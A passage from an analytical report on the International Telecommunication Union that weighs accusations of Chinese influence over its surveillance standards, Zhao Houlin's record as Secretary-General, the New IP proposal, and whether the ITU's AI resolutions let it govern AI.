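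There is better evidence that countries buy the equipment. Wouters cites research by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, 36 of them members of China's Belt and Road Initiative. Biometric Update gives the example of Uganda, which bought face recognition cameras from Huawei. But a government can buy cameras without adopting any ITU standard, and the face recognition draft never became a Recommendation that Uganda could adopt.

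Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, told Axios that China offers poorer countries equipment and money on condition that they use its standards, which makes the systems hard to replace later. This is plausible, since a city that has installed one supplier's cameras and databases has good reason to buy compatible ones. However, he gave no example there, and if a loan already specifies the equipment, an ITU standard may make little difference to the sale.

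ITIF doubts that a bad standard would have much effect. It argues that firms would not use an abusive face recognition standard if key markets, including the United States and the United Kingdom, refused to accept it. It adds that it is unclear who uses the ITU's 2012 standard on deep packet inspection, a method of examining the contents of internet traffic, which raised similar fears about surveillance. The market argument is weaker for a company that expects to sell mainly in Africa, the Middle East or Asia. Such a company could use a Recommendation to reassure a ministry there even if no European city would buy the product.

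Egypt's support for the street light standard shows that an African government took an active interest in one of these texts, but not that Egypt made the standard part of its own policy. The worry about adoption is reasonable, but the critics have not documented it for surveillance standards.

### Face recognition standards at other organisations

Other organisations also set standards for face recognition. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, authorised the drafting of one on 3 December 2020, less than two weeks before China Telecom's last reported attempt to get its draft through the ITU. The IEEE standard sets functional, performance and security requirements for face recognition systems and was published in March 2023 (IEEE, 2023). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a standard on face image quality, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part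 5*, which is meant to reduce recognition errors. Its uses include passports, banking and border control.

These examples suggest that the ITU draft was contentious because of its contents and likely users, since face recognition itself was an ordinary subject for a standard. A police force or a bank can use the same measure of image quality, which does not determine whom either of them looks for. ITIF goes further and claims that we don't hear of human rights concerns at the IEEE, ISO and similar bodies because they are open to outside participation, which guards against bad proposals. That may be part of the explanation, but a lack of complaints can also mean that few critics are watching. The ITU draft itself was on the work programme for two years before it made headlines.

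### Human rights experts and the ITU's reply

The ITU did not immediately answer the South China Morning Post's request for comment. ITIF cites a statement by the ITU department that handles study groups that civil society and consumer protection organisations rarely attend standards meetings, which largely confirms Ansari's complaint. ITIF notes that only members can see drafts, which is probably one reason for the low attendance, though the department did not mention it. Without a leak, a privacy group that had not joined could not have known that a draft required systems to record race.

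Zhao does not appear to have responded publicly to the story. He had no power to withdraw the draft, but as head of a UN agency accused of preparing a standard for ethnic profiling, he could have explained how the process worked or invited the UN's human rights office to take part.

Later, at a Plenipotentiary Conference, 54 countries, including all EU members, Ghana and Australia, called for a human rights-based approach to technical standards (Digital Watch, *54 countries outline support for human-centric approach*). The UN's human rights office examined the subject in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023). At a session that year, after Zhao had left, an ITU speaker repeated a call for the office to join the ITU's study groups and focus groups, according to the ITU's captions (2023).

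Attendance is a problem for governments too. Study Group 21, which now handles video surveillance, drew 499 participants from only 39 countries to its first meeting in January 2025, according to ITU (2025). Noah Luo of Huawei chaired it. In May 2025 the ITU's standards advisory group discussed human rights and asked for a survey to find out how aware study group leaders were of the issues and how these might affect their work. ITU (2026) reported that most respondents recognised the subject's relevance.

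## Is the ITU too open to state influence to govern AI?

Governments elect the ITU's leaders and set its mandate, so it is open to state influence by design. But the most contentious Chinese proposals of Zhao's term failed once enough other governments opposed them, which suggests that one state can achieve little there when others organise against it. The ITU also has no mandate to govern AI. Its member states could not agree on an AI resolution in 2018, and the resolutions they passed in 2022 and 2024 tied the ITU's AI work to telecommunications. Zhao promoted Chinese policy and asked for fair treatment of Huawei, but his critics have not shown that he changed a standard.

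### The charge against Zhao

Two American think tanks, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which is hawkish on China, made the most detailed case against Zhao. Both wanted Washington to compete harder for posts at the ITU, so they were arguing for a policy as well as judging his record. Heritage's *Chinese Leadership Corrupts Another U.N. Organization* (Schaefer, Cheng and Kitchen, 2020) accused him of championing Beijing's priorities in breach of his duty of neutrality. Its *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* (Schaefer and Pletka, 2022) added that he had disregarded his oath. FDD's *International Telecommunication Union* (2021) called him "a loud defender of Huawei".

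The United States was then urging its allies to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, out of their 5G networks because it feared espionage. Both Heritage pieces say that Zhao dismissed this as a "loser's attitude", and then quote remarks he made to reporters in Geneva on 5 April 2019. They appear to be mistaken about the phrase, because Miles (2019), who reported those remarks for Reuters in *Huawei allegations driven by politics not evidence*, attributed it to Huawei.

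Zhao said there was "no proof so far" for the worries about Huawei's equipment. He wanted the company to have equal opportunities to bid, and said countries could accuse it if they found something wrong once the equipment was running. He thought it unfair to blacklist Huawei without such a finding. He also said nobody had brought a proposal about 5G security to the ITU's study group on security, which included an official from the US Department of Homeland Security.

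FDD's quotation comes from another interview that spring, in The National's *UN's ITU says no evidence Huawei 5G equipment poses security concerns*. Zhao said the ITU had not come across any evidence against the equipment. He also said that Huawei had to follow all security standards, and that countries that didn't like one manufacturer could switch to another. FDD left out the last two points, which make him sound less like Huawei's advocate.

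Zhao and his critics disagreed about what justifies excluding a supplier. He wanted evidence of wrongdoing, whereas Schaefer and colleagues argued that Chinese law gives the government access to any information that crosses Huawei's networks. If they are right, a country has reason to be careful even without proof that the company has spied. Zhao's position was reasonable for the head of a telecoms agency with many competing companies among its members. But it also suited Huawei best, and he might have done better to leave the subject to governments.

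His remarks on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, are harder to reconcile with neutrality. He called it "an express train that once you get on, you can join forces with China" in China Daily's *ITU vows to join hands with China*, from April 2019. Heritage attributes the vow to "join hands" to him, but the phrase comes from the newspaper's headline, though he did say that he hoped to deepen ties. His reason was financial, since half of the world's population had no internet access, networks in very poor areas rarely earn revenue, and the ITU always needed funds for projects. He hoped other countries would follow China's lead.

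Zhao had made a similar case in 2017, when he said in China Daily's *ITU official vows to boost connectivity* that the Belt and Road Initiative gave countries a better chance of raising funds for networks. He also told Chinese state television, "We are proud of the Belt and Road Initiative" (Zhang, 2017, *ITU Chief*). The need for funds explains why he would welcome Chinese investment, but not why the head of a UN agency would be proud of one member state's foreign policy.

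Zhao does not seem to have answered the charge of partiality directly. The closest he came was probably telling The National that the ITU's standards "will be the same for everyone".

### What Zhao did

The clearest act on record is an agreement the ITU signed with China at the first Belt and Road Forum in 2017 to help countries strengthen their networks. Two years later, Zhao said that cooperation with China had led to training centres in Afghanistan and construction projects in Africa, among other things. He thought it "highly likely" that he would sign a further deal with the Export-Import Bank of China. Belt and Road Portal's *ITU looks forward to further cooperation with China* (2022) reports that he said, near the end of his term, that the agreement had yielded concrete results.

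The agreement associated the ITU's name with a Chinese programme and had some bearing on AI. Schaefer and Pletka quote a speech at the same forum in which President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI and smart cities. However, they do not connect the agreement to any decision on a standard, and they concede there is little evidence that China's expansion abroad has won it other countries' support in the ITU.

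They also hold Zhao responsible for an increase in Chinese professional staff from nine to 13, while the number of Americans fell from nine to seven. The 13 Chinese staff made up about 3.6 per cent of the ITU's 365 professional staff. Based on the figures in the same Heritage report, China paid roughly 5 per cent of member states' contributions, so its nationals still held fewer posts than its payments might suggest. The gap was wider for the United States, which paid 7.6 per cent while Americans held under 2 per cent of the posts. These figures don't show whether Zhao favoured Chinese applicants.

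Another accusation concerns Zhao's years as head of the standardization bureau. According to Schaefer and colleagues, he fought to let Chinese national authorities hand out internet addresses directly, which would have increased governments' control over the internet. His support for this change is better evidence of his views than a polite interview. But it did not become the general system. *WTSA-24*, by the internet governance research group DNSRF, explains that addresses are still allocated by regional registries, which are community organisations led by the private sector.

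Chinese backing for Zhao's candidacy was fairly ordinary. He thanked a Chinese vice-minister in his 2014 acceptance speech, according to TelecomTV's *The ITU elects its new Secretary General*. At the 2018 conference, two British ministers hosted a lunch to promote Britain's candidate for deputy, as ICANN's *ITU PP-18* records. The United States later set up a campaign website for Doreen Bogdan-Martin.

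Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*, accepts that a Secretary-General can steer the organisation's overall direction, but argues that day-to-day technical work determines what goes into standards. If so, China's delegations to study groups matter more than the Secretary-General's nationality.

### New IP

In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU's standards sector to begin work on a new kind of network. The proposal became known as New IP, after the Internet Protocol, the rules networks use to address and forward data. Huawei also took it to an ITU focus group in January 2020. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the existing internet standards bodies, says the aim is to redesign the protocol to support new services by 2030.

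The main technical objection was that a second set of protocols would divide the internet. Internet Society (2020) warned that the proposal would probably produce several networks that could not work with one another, defeating one of its own purposes. It wanted study groups to compare the proposal with existing industry work first. Critics also objected on political grounds. The Financial Times, in a passage that both Heritage pieces quote, reported their fears that the design would "bake authoritarianism into the architecture" of the web. ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators, who were potential customers for the equipment, also opposed the proposal.

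The proposal reached two study groups as a set of new Questions, or areas of study. Both groups met in the week before Christmas 2020. *Status update ITU discussions* (Hogewoning, 2021) lists the opponents as the European Commission, all 27 EU member states, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, along with several industry bodies. Hogewoning worked for one of those bodies, the European address registry RIPE NCC, but the ITU's record supports his account of the outcome. According to the ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting (virtual, 18 December 2020)* (2020), one of the groups found no consensus on the texts, on creating the Questions, on consulting member states or even on continuing the discussion.

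Heritage counts New IP against Zhao because the ITU gave China a forum for it. But any member can submit a proposal, and neither Heritage piece describes anything Zhao did to help New IP. China and its companies could put an ambitious plan before the ITU and keep it under discussion for over a year, but they could not get work started because new Questions need consensus.

The face recognition draft had passed this first stage in 2017, when fewer governments were paying attention, and opponents did not stop it until 2021. A state with enough engineers to attend many groups can also try again, so opponents have to keep watching. NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC* reports that elements of New IP kept reappearing in other study groups after the December decision.

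Russia had even less success using the consensus rule at the standards sector's 2024 assembly in New Delhi. It blocked North American and European nominations for study group posts, so the assembly held a rare vote. According to DNSRF, the North American and European candidates won every post with an average of 82 of 92 votes, while the Russian candidates averaged 42 of 94 and won none.

### Is a body of governments the right place for AI?

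Much of the argument against the ITU comes from the older dispute over internet governance. Most of the internet's technical functions are run by multistakeholder bodies, such as ICANN, which coordinates domain names. In these bodies, companies, engineers and civil society take part with or without governments. Schaefer and Pletka want these bodies to keep their role because only governments have full rights at the ITU. They fear that authoritarian governments would use a stronger ITU to spread censorship. China and Russia gave some grounds for this fear in a joint statement of June 2021, which called for a larger role for the ITU and more posts for the two countries in its governing bodies.

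The ITU has also been slow to open its work to outsiders. Its council's working group on internet policy admits only member states, and proposals to open it failed in 2018, as RIPE Labs' *ITU Plenipotentiary 2018* (2018) reported. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* describes similar attempts that also failed. Outsiders cannot read draft standards either, as ITIF complained. Excluding them would matter more for rules on AI than for a telephone protocol, because the people an AI system is used to judge are rarely members of the ITU.

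Another objection is that the ITU's expertise is in telecommunications. Experience in connecting hospitals to networks does not necessarily qualify an agency to judge whether their diagnostic software is safe. The ITU brought in the World Health Organization to help with that subject, which was probably sensible, but it would need many such partners to govern AI in general.

The best argument for the ITU is that nearly every country belongs to it. Schaefer and Pletka admit that many governments feel marginalised by the multistakeholder approach, and ICANN observed in 2018 that many in Africa and parts of Asia and Latin America looked to the ITU for guidance on cybersecurity. A country without a large technology industry may have little influence in a body that companies lead, but at the ITU it has the same vote as the United States.

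But member states don't always take part in the ITU's decisions. Delegates from only 34 countries attended the study group meeting that rejected New IP, so most member states had no direct part in a decision about the future design of the internet. Universal membership is also a better argument for using the UN than for using the ITU in particular, because UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has nearly as many members and also works on AI.

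Critics of China's role have probably overstated its influence on the ITU's standards. Schaefer and Pletka report that China submitted 830 technical specifications on wired communications in 2019, more than the next three countries combined, but this figure measures effort, not how many of the specifications became standards. They also claim that Chinese companies had to take phones into voting booths to prove how they had voted. Companies have no vote in the ITU, so the story, if true, presumably concerns another body, such as the industry group that writes mobile network specifications.

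FDD acknowledges that the United States had twice as many Sector members as China, but argues that the Chinese members follow a single directive. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* criticizes China's growing presence at the ITU, but notes that Beijing held a smaller share of leadership posts than it considered proportionate.

Elections have also gone differently from how critics of the one-state-one-vote rule might have feared. In 2022 Bogdan-Martin, an American, beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25, according to Klotz. She won a second term in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). The complaint that a Chinese official runs the ITU is therefore out of date, but the objections to closed drafts and limited expertise apply whoever is in charge.

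### What the AI resolutions allow

Member states first tried to agree on an AI resolution at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Dubai in 2018. The early talks were good-natured, according to ICANN, although Sweden argued that AI was essentially outside the ITU's scope because it was neither a telecoms platform nor a service. The later talks were long and sometimes bitter. One side wanted the text to exclude "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies", as RIPE Labs reported, and the conference dropped the resolution in its final session.

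ICANN described the disputed issues in general as dividing Europe, the Americas and Australasia from the Arab states, Africa and, in part, China and Russia. The same conference had re-elected Zhao with almost every vote, but governments were evidently unwilling to give the ITU full freedom on AI.

Four years later in Bucharest, shortly before Zhao left office, the member states agreed on Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). It limits the ITU's AI work to the organisation's "mandate and core competencies". The ITU may study AI related to telecommunications, use it to make networks more efficient and help build the networks that AI needs. The Secretary-General is to continue AI for Good with other UN agencies and report to the ITU's Council every year. The resolution does not mention governing or regulating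 AI, and it acknowledges the AI work of UNESCO, the OECD and other organisations.

The 2024 New Delhi assembly adopted another AI resolution, number 101, for the standards sector. According to DNSRF, it covers the application of AI to telecommunications and information technology. Some delegations had wanted the sector to work on making AI safe and trustworthy, and one proposal called for a new council group on AI, but opponents kept both out. ITU (2024) nevertheless presented AI as one of the assembly's main priorities.

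These limits are looser than they sound. A network of cameras is also information technology, and the ITU approved its standard on vehicle recognition in surveillance footage a year after the New Delhi assembly. ICANN said in 2018 that the lack of a resolution was unlikely to keep the ITU out of AI, and ITU members approved a framework for machine learning in networks the following year. The states that kept AI safety out of Resolution 101 may have prevented the ITU from becoming an AI regulator, but they also left its engineers with no clear instruction to consider safety in the AI standards they were writing anyway.

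The most recent Plenipotentiary Conference ended in Doha in November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 179 participating states reached consensus on priorities that included AI. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) lists AI alongside connectivity and the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, governments agreed to advance AI standards, but questions about the ITU's role in internet governance remained open. It is unclear whether governments changed Resolution 214, but advancing standards would fit within it.

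### Hosting talks and making rules

The UN has given its main new work on AI governance to bodies other than the ITU. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess research without prescribing policy. The Assembly, not the ITU, appoints them on the recommendation of the UN Secretary-General. The dialogue lets governments and others discuss AI governance, and the Assembly scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit.

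The ITU could make binding rules on AI only if governments agreed on a treaty. One precedent is the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that member states can revise at a special conference. Arab and African states pressed for such a conference in 2018, but Europe and the Americas resisted, and the two sides settled for another expert group.
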